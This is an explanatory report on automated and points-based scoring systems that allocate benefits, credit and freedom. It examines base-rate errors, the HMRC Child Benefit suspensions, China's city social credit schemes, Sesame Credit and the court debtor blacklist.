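# What real scoring systems show about letting AI allocate life chances

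## How a score comes to decide what a person gets

Behavioural scoring means giving people a number or grade, called a behavioural score, based on records of their conduct or circumstances, and treating them differently according to the result. A lender may consult a score before setting an interest rate, and a welfare office may consult one before choosing whose claim to check. These decisions affect people's life chances, meaning their access to goods that shape a life, such as income, housing, credit, work and free movement. In *Classification situations*, Fourcade and Healy (2013) traced how credit scores sort borrowers into different interest rates and loan terms, and argued that the resulting advantages and disadvantages accumulate.

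These systems matter to the debate about AI because they already automate allocation. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the term "automated decision systems" for everything from a simple regression to a large language model, and argue that their findings about institutions apply whichever model an institution uses. That seems right for the parts of the process outside the model, such as who keeps the records and whether anyone hears a complaint. New systems keep arriving. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to select claims for review in Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In South Africa the High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant unconstitutional,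 and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

### From record to appeal

Suppose a woman in the United States receives food aid under SNAP, the federal programme. The system that handles her case is based mostly on *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how state offices could choose which cases to recheck.

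A score begins with records. The simulated model uses her household's size, income, deductions and shelter costs, the size of her benefit relative to the maximum, and the time since an office last approved her. None of these measures honesty. A record can also act as a proxy, a feature that stands in for something else, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. When records come from police or inspectors, they partly reflect whom those officials were watching. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of the tools that American courts use before trial, proves under simplified assumptions that if heavier policing gives the innocent members of one group more recorded "risk factors", a flag will be wrong more often for that group, even when both groups offend at the same rate.

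Next, someone has to choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For the food-aid model, the label is whether an earlier check found a payment error, which is close to what the office wants to know. Often the label is much further from what developers want to predict. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Against Predictive Optimization*. A child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to detect maltreatment, but its label is placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years, which are actions by agencies and callers. A health-care model meant to find the sickest patients predicted their costs instead, so people with poor access to care could look healthier than they were.

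The software then computes the score, which for our claimant is a probability that her case contains an error. The simulation uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small branching rules, each fitted to reduce the prediction errors left by the ones before.

A probability affects what happens to a person only when it is compared with a threshold, the score at which treatment changes. In the simulation, staff start with the riskiest case and work down the list until they run out of time. Whether anyone rechecks this woman's claim therefore depends on how many reviewers the office employs and how the other cases score. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe the same arrangement for scarce services, where the budget runs out partway through some "cutoff category" of applicants. Banks tend to set two thresholds.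 *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) explains that a bank may approve low-scoring transactions, send ambiguous ones to an analyst and block high-scoring ones, often long before it learns which were fraudulent.

Narayanan (2025) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that choosing the threshold is a judgement about harm, which researchers often avoid making. One exception he describes is a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between suffering certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents rated even short spells in jail as so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants who warrant detention.

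A person or a computer then acts on the score, though people do not always follow it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to history and did not account for context, and they rarely changed a decision to match it. Such scepticism can prevent a bad score from doing damage, but it wastes the money spent on a good score if nobody uses it.

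The last step is appeal, which is any way a person can have someone review and correct a score or a decision based on it. Our claimant might show the reviewer a rent receipt. Narayanan observes that agencies and vendors resist such protections because they require human staff, and cutting staff costs was a large part of the reason for automating.

### Points schemes, risk models and blacklists

Public debate, especially about China's social credit system, confuses points schemes, risk models and blacklists. A points scheme adds or removes a fixed number of points for each act on a published list, so anyone with the list and an accurate record of a person's acts can recompute the score. A risk model is a statistical model that uses past cases to estimate how likely a person is to default, make an error or commit fraud. It can rate someone as high risk because she resembles people who broke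 a rule, even if she has broken none. A blacklist is a list of people who face set restrictions because of a specific finding, such as a court's ruling that they have not paid a debt, and it involves no score.

Many American pretrial tools add up points for past convictions and missed court dates, as a points scheme does, but they can still be risk models. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, is a risk model because it was developed from data on 1.5 million past cases. The distinction matters most to someone who wants to object. She can challenge a points scheme by arguing that she never committed the act, and a blacklist by arguing that the finding was wrong. But a risk model's prediction about her may be wrong even if every fact it uses is correct.

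Even a list of specific findings can be a poor guide to who committed fraud. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles* (2026) examined official US lists of health-care providers whom the authorities had excluded or struck off. Of 83 revocations, only two were for billing abuse or false information. The largest group, 27, was for failures to meet standards or enrolment rules. A model that used "revoked" as its label for fraud would learn mostly from providers who were revoked for other reasons.

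### Four ways the chain fails

Some automated decisions need none of these three devices, but even a plain matching rule can go badly wrong, as a recent British case shows. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to families living in the UK. To help it find claimants who had moved abroad, the Home Office, which runs the borders, compared airline records with the list of claimants and passed on those who appeared to have been away for more than 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries from August 2025, and in each case it suspended payment at once and only then asked for proof of residence. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Ireland and over the land border appeared to have emigrated. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that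 wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who also appeared to have emigrated, although they never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

HMRC confirmed that about 38% of the matches it investigated were ineligible. Another 59% were eligible or were dropped after a check of payroll records. Counts of the families affected differ. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants were suspended without warning, while The Detail gives a figure of around 13,700, which is closer to 59% of the total.

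This case shows two of the four failures that recur in scoring systems. One is scope creep, the use of data or scores for purposes other than the one they were made for. It happens at the start of the chain, when an office borrows records, and again after the scoring step, when a finished score is reused elsewhere. The Home Office's travel data was used as evidence about family benefits, and *Classification situations* notes that credit scores spread into insurance, real estate and employment.

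The other is failed appeal, which happens at the last step, when the process for correcting a mistake is missing, too slow or too hard to use. When HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions to people who had travelled within the European Economic Area, it had already stopped their payments. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove they are eligible before any suspension.

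A score is opaque when the scored person, the official or an outsider cannot learn how it was produced. Opacity arises when the software turns records into a number, but a secret threshold or an undisclosed data source also causes it. Our food-aid claimant could know every figure in her file and still not know why she ranked above her neighbour.

A feedback loop occurs when a score's consequences change the data or behaviour that later scores depend on. Wang and colleagues give the example of a court that sets bail high because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, when the high bail itself can make reoffending more likely. Simple mathematical models can trace this effect.

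### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when a chain has none of these faults, most of the people it flags can be innocent. This can happen when the base rate, the share of a group that has the trait the model is meant to detect, is low.

In an illustrative example, 100,000 people each claim a benefit, and 2% of the claims contain errors. A model flags 80% of the claims with errors and 10% of the rest.

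| | In error | Not in error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The model flags 1,600 people rightly and 9,800 wrongly, so its false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who did nothing wrong, is 86%. This is easily confused with the false positive rate, the share of people who did nothing wrong but were flagged, which is 10%. The false positive share, the wrongly flagged as a percentage of everyone in the group, is 9.8%. An agency can truthfully quote the 10%, but the 86% is the rate that applies to claimants who receive a letter. Where base rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot equalise all such rates at once. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, because this model classifies 89.8% of claimants correctly and a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

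Pollanen puts the relation in a formula. Write π for the base rate and LR, the likelihood ratio, for how many times more often the model flags a true case than a false one. The share of flags that are right is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

In the example, LR is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, and the formula gives a 14% chance that a flag is right. For flags to be right half the time at a 2% base rate, LR would have to be 49. A model that caught 80% of errors could then wrongly flag only about 1.6% of blameless claimants, down from 10%. Pollanen estimates that the pretrial tools in use have LRs of roughly 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores so that the stated probabilities match actual rates does not help, because it leaves everyone in the same order.

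If 20% of the claimants had been in error, the same model would have been wrong about only a third of those it flagged. So a tool that works tolerably in one place can fail in another with the same code. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's original data, and that courts there detain too many people as a result.

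The 2% is plausible. HMRC puts fraud and error in Child Benefit at 2.0% of spending, though that is a share of money rather than of people. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer by a minister, gives 2.2% for benefit fraud overall.

How much the 9,800 false flags matter depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. A false discovery rate of 86% may be acceptable for finding 1,600 errors if a clerk spends ten minutes with each file while payments continue, but it is very hard to defend if a flag stops a family's income. In October 2026 the minister relied on a similar distinction, answering that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Choosing claims for review, as in the trial reported a month later, is consistent with that answer. A claimant would need to know whether payments continue during the review.

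### What each kind of evidence can show

Many bad arguments about scoring use one kind of evidence where the question needs another. Rule books and official papers show what an institution meant to do. HMRC's own equality assessment, for example, expected eligible claimants to face a small administrative burden, but the letter was 14 pages long. Finding out what happens in practice takes fieldwork and surveys, which cover only the places that allow it and the people willing to talk.

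An official inquiry can establish why something happened. The National Audit Office report counts as one, although an auditor produced it. HMRC's pilot had checked payroll records before contacting anyone, but the full scheme dropped that step. The auditors found that HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on and thought the check too complicated for temporary staff. This explains one failure convincingly but does not show how common such failures are.

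Audits, meaning outside tests of a model, show how the model behaves. Narayanan cites journalists who digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video and found that a video-interview tool then scored the candidate much higher. Their test doesn't show whether an employer ever rejected someone because their background lacked a bookshelf.

A live trial, which runs a system on real cases under observation, gives more direct evidence of the system's consequences, but only for the version tested. HMRC confirmed that 54% of the matches it investigated in its pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the later rollout. The rollout used different checks and letters, and HMRC attributes the drop to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

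To learn how a score affects people's lives, researchers look for natural experiments, in which a change affects one group of people but not another for reasons unrelated to their conduct. But other things can change at the same time. For example, pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment, but Liu and colleagues warn that such successes are hard to separate from wider reforms of prosecution.

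Lawsuits can force a company or an agency to disclose information it would rather keep private, and a ruling settles whether the practice was lawful. But lawsuits start with people who know that a score harmed them and can find a lawyer, so the cases are a poor sample.

Moon and Guha's model of a queue for permanent housing used shelter counts from a North American city and assumed that homeless families came before single adults. When there were homes for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees received one, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, even though refugees had no priority over others in the same category. The ranking and the shortage together produced this gap. Its size in a real city would depend on whether officials there rank people so strictly.

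The newest kind of evidence comes from experiments with language models. Researchers can give a model two case files that differ in one detail and compare the grades, which isolates the effect of that detail much more cleanly than court records can. Such an experiment tests only that model under those instructions, and it leaves out the official who would have to decide what to do with the grade.

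## Rule books, fieldwork and surveys: China's city points schemes

Several dozen Chinese cities set up their own points schemes, most of them crude and a few harsh, and these schemes are the real evidence about scoring citizens in China. No single score decides who in China may borrow, travel or get a good job, although many people outside the country believe that its government uses AI to watch every citizen and compute one.

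### How the single score came to be believed

The belief grew from real announcements. In May 2014, ChinaFile's *Why Are There No Credit Scores in China?* (2014) cited a state-media report that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, wanted a nationwide system to track each citizen's credit history by 2017. A month later, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), a blueprint for a network covering the credit records of "members of society".

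Keeping records on people does not require scoring them, and scholars disagree about how much scoring China's cabinet, the State Council, intended. Brussee writes in *China's social credit score* that the main blueprints never mentioned scoring individuals on a large scale, and that the State Council only proposed to "explore" personal integrity scores in late 2016. But Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, describe the same outline as a plan to score business owners, officials and the whole public, so foreign readers who expected a national score had some basis for it.

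But they were largely picturing a private company's scheme. In 2015 Ant Financial, the finance arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit, a three-digit score for users of its payment app, Alipay. ChinaTalk (2018), a Dutch website, attributes much of the confusion to a widely shared video that Extra Credits released that December. The video wrongly described Sesame Credit as a government system that Alibaba was building with its arch-rival Tencent. Journalists then compared China with "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people constantly rate one another. The Dutch public broadcaster NOS told viewers that every Chinese citizen had a score and could lose points for being unkind to a dumpling seller. ChinaTalk's writer admits to having also used the "Nosedive" comparison in a presentation for a client.

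Such mistakes are easy to make because the term "social credit" covers several largely unrelated systems. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, lists government blacklists, a state-run register of financial credit, commercial scores and the city schemes. At the national level, the authorities mostly act on individuals through blacklists, one of which bars people who owe court-ordered debts from planes and fast trains. Chen and Grossklags (2025) confirm in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* that no scoring system covers the whole country.

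### Suining, Rongcheng and Suzhou

Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began scoring its residents in 2010. Kuo (2024) sets out the rules in *Social Credit System in China*. Everyone started with 1,000 points. The county allotted only 150 of these to loans, credit cards and contracts, and 530 to "social administration", which included theft, bribery, traffic offences, breaches of family-planning rules and spreading rumours online. Residents with more than 970 points ranked A and those with fewer than 600 ranked D. A prison sentence put someone in C for five years, regardless of the rest of their record. Brussee adds that Suining reportedly deducted points for online comments and for petitioning, a legal way for Chinese citizens to bring a grievance to the government.

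People with good scores were promised advantages in work and education and a better chance of joining the Communist Party. Global Voices' *China County Citizens Subject to Moral Appraisal* (2010) collected the reactions after the county put its first 812 names online. One blogger pointed out that it is mostly the poor who spit in the street and sell goods in forbidden places. An editor at Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that ordinary people would be punished heavily for tiny mistakes while officials who broke the law still lived comfortably. In two months the county had gathered 1,064 good records and 3,352 bad ones, and the scheme's director argued that publishing only 1,928 of the bad ones showed how careful it was. State media joined the criticism, and some critics likened the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces issued in occupied China. The county gave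 up the grading. Kuo reports that four years later an official admitted that the scheme's reach and effect had been much smaller than expected.

The scheme in Rongcheng, a city on the coast of Shandong province, lasted longer and punished more. It also started everyone at 1,000 points. Kuo counts 570 ways for a resident to lose points and 150 ways to earn them under the 2016 rules. Drunk driving sent a person straight to grade B, and a place on the courts' list of debtors meant a D. Residents graded C or D could lose social benefits and subsidies, and could face limits or bans on loans and recruitment. On paper at least, this behavioural score governed life chances.

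Rongcheng collected some of the information for its scores by hand. In *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, Gan followed Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in a Rongcheng village, who walked around with pen and paper recording her neighbours' good deeds and stacked the completed forms on her bed. The village committee gave high scorers extra rice, cooking oil and cash, while residents lost points for littering or neglecting an elderly parent. A reporter's account in a U.S. House of Representatives (2018) hearing record describes a staff of eight managing the scores of Rongcheng's 740,000 adults. Eight people could not observe that many residents themselves, so they depended on what police, courts and village committees had already recorded.

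Suzhou, a city of 10.6 million people near Shanghai, came closest to the high-tech image. It launched its Osmanthus score, named after the city flower, in 2015 with help from Ant. Everyone began at 100 on a scale from 0 to 200. Kuo reports that the score drew on 243 items, which the designers weighted by comparing factors two at a time, a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’* reports that residents gained points by giving blood or volunteering and lost them through loan defaults, crimes and traffic offences. The city also planned to penalise people who cheated in online games, but it never did. High scorers got cheaper public transport and could borrow library books without a deposit. Caixin Global wrote that a score could also make bank loans easier or harder to get, whereas Kuo found that low scorers mainly missed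 the perks.

### Sesame Credit

Ant's part in Suzhou helps to explain why people confuse the city schemes with Sesame Credit, but the two had different owners and aims. Kuo notes that only about 350 million people had credit records with the central bank at the end of 2014. Ant hoped to judge people without these records by their shopping. The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* reports an executive's suggestion that beer buyers might be less trustworthy than nappy buyers. A user's friends also accounted for 5% of the score.

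Sesame Credit scores ran from 350 to 950, according to The Nation, and good customers earned privileges such as hotel stays without a deposit. In 2017 the central bank refused it a licence. Its operator, Ant, was judging customers' credit while also lending to them and handling their payments, and Ant's sister companies ran the shops where those customers spent their money. A customer could raise her score by shopping more with Alibaba, which is weak evidence that she would repay a loan. Sesame Credit still operates as a voluntary service.

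Sesame Credit was not completely separate from the state. It reportedly used the courts' published list of debtors to lower scores, according to ChinaTalk, which found no evidence that data flowed automatically in bulk the other way. A court finding could therefore lower a debtor's private score, which is scope creep even if the two systems don't merge.

### What the rule books reward and punish

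The most detailed study of a single scheme is by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, and SCCEI summarises it. They studied "Meritown", their name for a county-level city of a million people. Officials held up its scheme as a national model. They coded all 389 rules in the city's 2019 rule book, read 45 other local documents, and between 2019 and 2022 observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. Agencies such as the traffic police supplied some of the data, and neighbourhood committee staff reported everyday conduct such as how people put out their rubbish. Households paid less for heating at the top grade, and the police monitored people at the bottom grade.

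Laws or regulations already penalised 66% of the acts for which the city deducted points. In penalising the rest, the city went beyond the law. The rule book also listed 71 severe offences that immediately lowered a person's grade. A quarter of these were political, and two thirds of the political ones involved petitioning local government. Officials dislike petitions because they are complaints about officials, and this scheme let officials mark down the people who complained. Suining reportedly used its points the same way almost ten years earlier.

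Liu and Rona-Tas also found that 28% of the penalties applied to rural residents and 12% to urban ones, while urban residents had access to 48% of the opportunities for reward and rural residents to 6%. These figures show whom the designers had in mind, but not how many points each group actually lost, because they are shares of rules, some of which may never have been applied.

Chen and Grossklags collected public documents and apps between February and May 2024 and identified 56 personal scoring systems, 55 in cities and one covering the province of Hainan. They compared four in detail. China has nearly 700 cities, so fewer than one in ten had such a scheme. Other counts are lower. Kuo cites at least 21 in May 2019, and SCCEI gives 19 out of about 330 cities. The gap probably has to do with definitions, since SCCEI counts schemes that combine rewards with punishments, while most of the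 56 advertised only rewards and some barely had a scoring method.

The published tariffs look like this:

| Act | Points | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop | +2 | Village in Rongcheng | Gan |
| Giving the village a 3,000-yuan television | +30 | Village in Rongcheng | Gan |
| Having a son in the army in Tibet | +10 | Village in Rongcheng | Gan |
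| Getting a traffic ticket | −5 | Rongcheng | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Volunteering for 300 hours | +50 | "Meritown" | SCCEI |
| Abusing a family member | −50 | "Meritown" | SCCEI |
| Donating to charity | +20 | Changde | Chen and Grossklags |
| Smoking where it is banned | −30 | Changde | Chen and Grossklags |
| Donating more than 10,000 yuan | +3 | Yiwu | Chen and Grossklags |
| Ignoring a traffic signal | −1 | Yiwu | Chen and Grossklags |

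Points mean different things in different cities, so they can be compared only within a city. In "Meritown" someone who abuses a relative can get back to zero by volunteering, because the scheme simply adds up points, whereas a court would consider intent and context. In Yiwu a donation can offset the points lost for ignoring three traffic signals, but donations below 3,000 yuan earn nothing. Chen and Grossklags object that such schemes let the rich buy a reputation for trustworthiness. They also point out that publishing the point values makes this kind of gaming easy, but residents need those values to challenge a deduction.

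Some cities kept their scoring methods secret. None of the four cities that Chen and Grossklags compared published the weights of its main categories, and Hangzhou, which has a laboratory for refining its score, did not disclose its algorithm at all. Digital Asia Hub reports that officials in Fuzhou and Xiamen said they were working on machine learning and wanted to emulate Sesame Credit. They offered residents a telephone helpline for correcting wrong data, but this is not much use to someone who cannot find out how the data become a score.

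Such ambitions are not evidence of working AI. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, the German research institute MERICS found officials relying on Excel worksheets and the messaging app WeChat. Model cities reported collecting more than a billion pieces of information, yet even they produced at most one or two items of real credit data per resident. Kuo likewise concludes that most schemes never got beyond basic counting.

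All these studies rely on documents that governments chose to publish. Chen and Grossklags acknowledge that unpublished rules may exist, and say that new data laws have made fieldwork in China harder, especially for foreigners. Cities have the most reason to leave out penalties, particularly since Beijing banned them. The penalties listed in older documents are therefore stronger evidence than the absence of penalties from recent ones.

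### Who took part, and who approved

Few residents used the schemes. MERICS found that about 5% of people in Xiamen had activated their accounts, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou, and that even fewer used them regularly. Nobody The Nation's reporters spoke to in Hangzhou had heard of the municipal scheme. Hangzhou had more than five million registered users by the time of Chen and Grossklags's study, but people could register just to get a parking discount, so that figure does not show how many let the score guide their behaviour.

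Many officials were no keener. In late 2020, Tsai and colleagues interviewed 23 people in "City Z", another official model city, including six officials who worked on the programme and 11 members of the public. The researchers had expected an advanced system but found that it had stalled. Officials concentrated on rating businesses, where the rules were clearer, and did little about scoring the public, which they considered the riskiest part for their own careers. An official in another city said he could not work out what "credit" meant and asked whether the scholars could research it and tell him.

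Surveys nonetheless find that the public likes social credit. Chen and Grossklags cite Genia Kostka (2019), whose paper has "high levels of approval" in its title, and Chuncheng Liu (2022). Both found that support rises with social and economic status. Chen and Grossklags attribute this to the rewards, which favour city dwellers. The title of Li and Kostka's later study of participation in the government-run schemes, *Accepting but not engaging with it*, fits the figures from Xiamen and Wuhu.

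The overall level of approval in such surveys is hard to interpret because China censors criticism. Someone who dislikes the schemes may think it safer not to tell a stranger, and someone who likes them may have heard only praise. Differences between groups are more informative, provided that rich and poor respondents are about equally guarded, which nobody can check directly. The approval may also be sincere. ChinaTalk describes years of food scandals, counterfeit goods and unpaid wages, after which many people would welcome anything that promised to punish cheats.

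The wording of a question probably affects survey results too. In a China Youth Daily survey cited by MERICS, 83.9% of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it. People who say they approve of social credit in general may still not trust the local office to get their own record right.

### How Beijing reined in the cities

Chinese officials, lawyers and newspapers criticized the schemes despite censorship, and their objections had more effect than foreign alarm did. In 2015 the central bank halted a scheme in the city of Jiaxing for treating citizens unfairly. Lawyers argued that cities were restricting people's rights without legal authority and stretching "credit" to cover conduct unrelated to it. In July 2019 the NDRC announced that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them or limit their legal rights or access to basic public services.

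Not all local governments complied. In December 2019, Caixin Global's editorial *China Urgently Needs Standardized Punishments for Credit Violations* (2019) complained that local governments were competing to write credit rules, often about penalties. The following May, China Daily's *Zhoushan to implement new personal credit system* (2020) announced a points scheme that would penalise residents for spreading rumours or sorting their rubbish badly. By then, cities were also using their existing tools to respond to the pandemic. "Meritown" took 10 points from people without masks and gave up to 100 for helping with disease control, while other cities blacklisted people for refusing a mask or a test.

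At the end of 2020 the central government ruled that only serious violations of the law could justify blacklisting, and threatened to abolish local schemes that did not comply. Cities cancelled most of their experiments or quietly let them lapse, according to The China Story. Wenzhou had already switched to rewards only. Rongcheng rewrote its rules in 2021, cutting the grounds for deducting points from 570 to 70 and limiting them to legal violations and clear official findings. A missed loan payment, for example, no longer counted until a court or another authority had confirmed the debt. Participation also became voluntary. Brussee writes that residents had to apply to join, while Kuo writes that they could opt out, which would leave far more people in the scheme.

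Brussee's comparison of the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes is fair for a library card or a bus fare, but Kuo's material suggests that it makes Rongcheng's scheme sound more benign than it is. In 2022 and 2023, after the reform, the city was still advertising jobs for teachers and community workers that required a credit grade of at least B. Its top scorers could also enter hospital without a deposit for bills below 50,000 yuan and borrow up to 300,000 yuan without a guarantor. Missing out on the hospital "reward" may feel much like a penalty to a sick person who has to find the deposit. The ban on punishment removed the worst consequences of a low score, but scores still affected access to work, credit and health care.

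### The schemes in 2025 and 2026

German journalists who visited Rongcheng in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more, The China Story reports. But Beijing has not dropped the idea. In a June 2024 plan, the NDRC called for more work on points as incentives for citizens, and for progress on a national social credit law that had stalled since a first public draft in 2022. Ten cities had agreed in 2022 to work towards recognising one another's scores, so that a high scorer in one could claim benefits in the others. Chen and Grossklags note that wide agreements of this kind could produce some of the effects of a national score even if nobody builds one.

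The consultancy ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025* still describes a system with no single score, and reports that a 2025 central guideline stresses privacy and fair procedures for adding people or firms to lists and removing them. Businesses now get most of the attention. China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026) reports the tax authority's announcement that more companies have good records of paying tax and social security and that more are repairing bad ones. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (November 2026) reports a Chinese legal scholar's warning that adding AI to social credit could create surveillance on a large scale. The pilots used notebooks and spreadsheets, so they are poor evidence for or against his warning.

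### Political use and police surveillance

China's credit schemes gave cause for concern even without a single score, though writers who debunk that score sometimes leave the opposite impression. Daum's *Untrustworthy* corrects the myth but points out that China lacks the free press and independent courts that could expose or stop an abusive experiment. MERICS gives examples that involve blacklists and no score at all. Authorities in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest against compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. Officials could apply "credit" to whatever troubled them at the time because nobody had defined it.

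Even so, a general score would be a poor tool for repression. Brussee asks why Beijing would grade an entire population, most of which behaves as the government wants, when it has covert ways to suppress the dissidents it cares about. The police run separate systems for that purpose, including the camera programmes Skynet and Sharp Eyes and, in Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database for security forces. MERICS judges these systems to be far more invasive than social credit, which it calls the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects. Police systems also have trouble sharing data between regions, but they have advanced faster and under fewer legal limits, and by 2021 cameras covered almost the whole country. People singled out by these systems have no list of points to consult or score to contest.

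## Official records: China's blacklist of court debtors

The part of social credit that most clearly restricts individuals uses no score. Since October 2013, Chinese courts have published a blacklist of people and companies that have not complied with a judgment, and other authorities have restricted what those listed can do. MERICS found that, for individuals, the social credit system is largely about debt repayment. A debtor on the blacklist can find out which court listed her and why, unlike someone whom the police watch in secret.

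### From judgment to publication

A case starts with an ordinary ruling, such as an order to repay a loan or compensate the victim of a car crash. If the debtor doesn't pay, the creditor can ask the court to enforce the ruling. The court then sends the debtor a notice, which must include a warning about the list. If the creditor asks for the debtor to be listed, the court has 15 days to decide. The court can also list a debtor on its own initiative. The written decision must give reasons, and it takes effect on the day the court makes it.

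The Supreme People's Court (2013) originally made ability to pay a condition of every listing, so the list could accurately be described as naming people who can pay but refuse to. That is still the usual description, but the Supreme People's Court (2017) rewrote the conditions as six separate grounds, and only the first, refusing to pay despite being able to, mentions ability. The others are obstructing enforcement with violence or forged evidence, evading it by hiding assets or staging sham lawsuits, breaking the rules on declaring property, breaking an order that restricts spending, and refusing without good reason to honour a settlement. As the rules are written, a court could list someone who has no money because he failed to declare what little he owns.

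The court adds the debtor to a national public database that lists his age, what he owes, how much he has paid and what he did wrong. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, reports that the database partly obscures identity card numbers. Courts can also publicize debtors in newspapers, on television and on notice boards. In August 2026, courts in Jiangxi province released 132 names in a notice carried in Ifeng's *132 People Exposed at Once* (2026), which invited readers to look for people they knew and press them to pay.

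### The spending order and joint punishment

The travel bans come from a separate measure, the order restricting consumption. Courts must issue one to everyone on the blacklist, but they can also issue one to any other debtor who has missed the deadline in the enforcement notice, without finding that he was dishonest.

The order bars the debtor from planes, from every seat on the fastest class of train and from first class on other high-speed trains. The debtor also may not stay in expensive hotels, take holidays, buy property or send children to private schools with high fees. If the debtor is a company, its legal representative faces the restrictions too. A debtor who needs to make a forbidden purchase for their livelihood or business can ask the court for permission.

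The list adds publicity and "joint punishment", which deliberately extends the consequences of a court's finding by having other bodies impose their own restrictions. Courts send the list to government departments, banks and industry associations, which can use it in decisions about loans, licences, subsidies and public contracts. If the debtor works for the state, the court also tells the employer. Zhejiang Online (2016) reported that the Supreme People's Court had signed an agreement with 43 departments under which listed people could not join the civil service, take jobs in public institutions, run state firms, withdraw their housing savings or buy a home.

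Some of the effects fall on relatives. The ban on private schooling for debtors' children has a rationale, because a parent who can afford high fees can presumably pay a creditor. But MERICS found that some public schools also refused places to these children, which went beyond the list's official purpose and saved no money for anyone. Relatives can also help a debtor escape the restrictions. Zhang's *Strictly Distinguishing Dishonest from Incapable Debtors* relays a July 2025 court statement describing company bosses who made their mothers, aged nearly 90, the legal representatives of their firms.

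Debtors can also evade the restrictions. Cao describes a debtor in Jiangsu province, surnamed Gu, who illegally bought air and high-speed train tickets and made 25 trips abroad. He used his parents-in-law's bank cards for more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each, and a court eventually convicted him of refusing to comply with its judgment.

### How a debtor gets off the list

For a debtor listed on the first ground, the court must delete the entry within three working days after the debtor has paid or carried out a settlement, or after the court approves a written request from the creditor. The court must also delete the entry if it has closed the enforcement proceedings, at least two later searches have found no assets, and nobody has supplied a useful lead.

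People listed on the other five grounds cannot use these routes. They stay on the list for two years, or up to five for serious violence or repeated misconduct, though the court may remove them early if they pay or correct their conduct. The penniless man who did not declare his property could therefore stay on the list longer than someone the court wrongly thought could pay.

A person who disputes a listing applies to the court that made it, which has 15 days to respond. If it refuses, she has ten days to apply to the next court up, which has another 15 days. The listing stays in force in the meantime. HMRC similarly stopped child benefit before making inquiries, though here the debtor has at least had a judgment and a warning. If the court listed her on the first ground, she can win by showing that she paid or could not pay.

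### What the official counts leave out

The courts publish many figures about the list, which measure different things. The earliest figures below come from Cao (2017), *Information of 9 million defaulters made public since 2013*. The total for January 2026 appears only in the headline of a column by the credit researcher Liu Xinhai, shown beside his later Caixin article, *Can "Credit China" Cure Every Credit Problem?* The Supreme People's Court gave the change for 2025 in its annual work report (Supreme People's Court, 2026) and released the newest figure in October (Supreme People's Court, 2026).

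| Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to November 2017 | 8.87 million people named | Cao (2017) |
| 2013 to November 2017 | 3.4 million barred from buying high-speed rail tickets | Cao (2017) |
| 2024 | 2.457 million new listings, down 23.4% | Zhang |
| 2024 | 2.821 million removals through credit repair, up 35.4% | Zhang |
| October 2013 to June 2025 | 17.1 million payments or settlements under pressure | Zhang |
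| 2025 | Size of the list down 5.2% | Supreme People's Court, work report |
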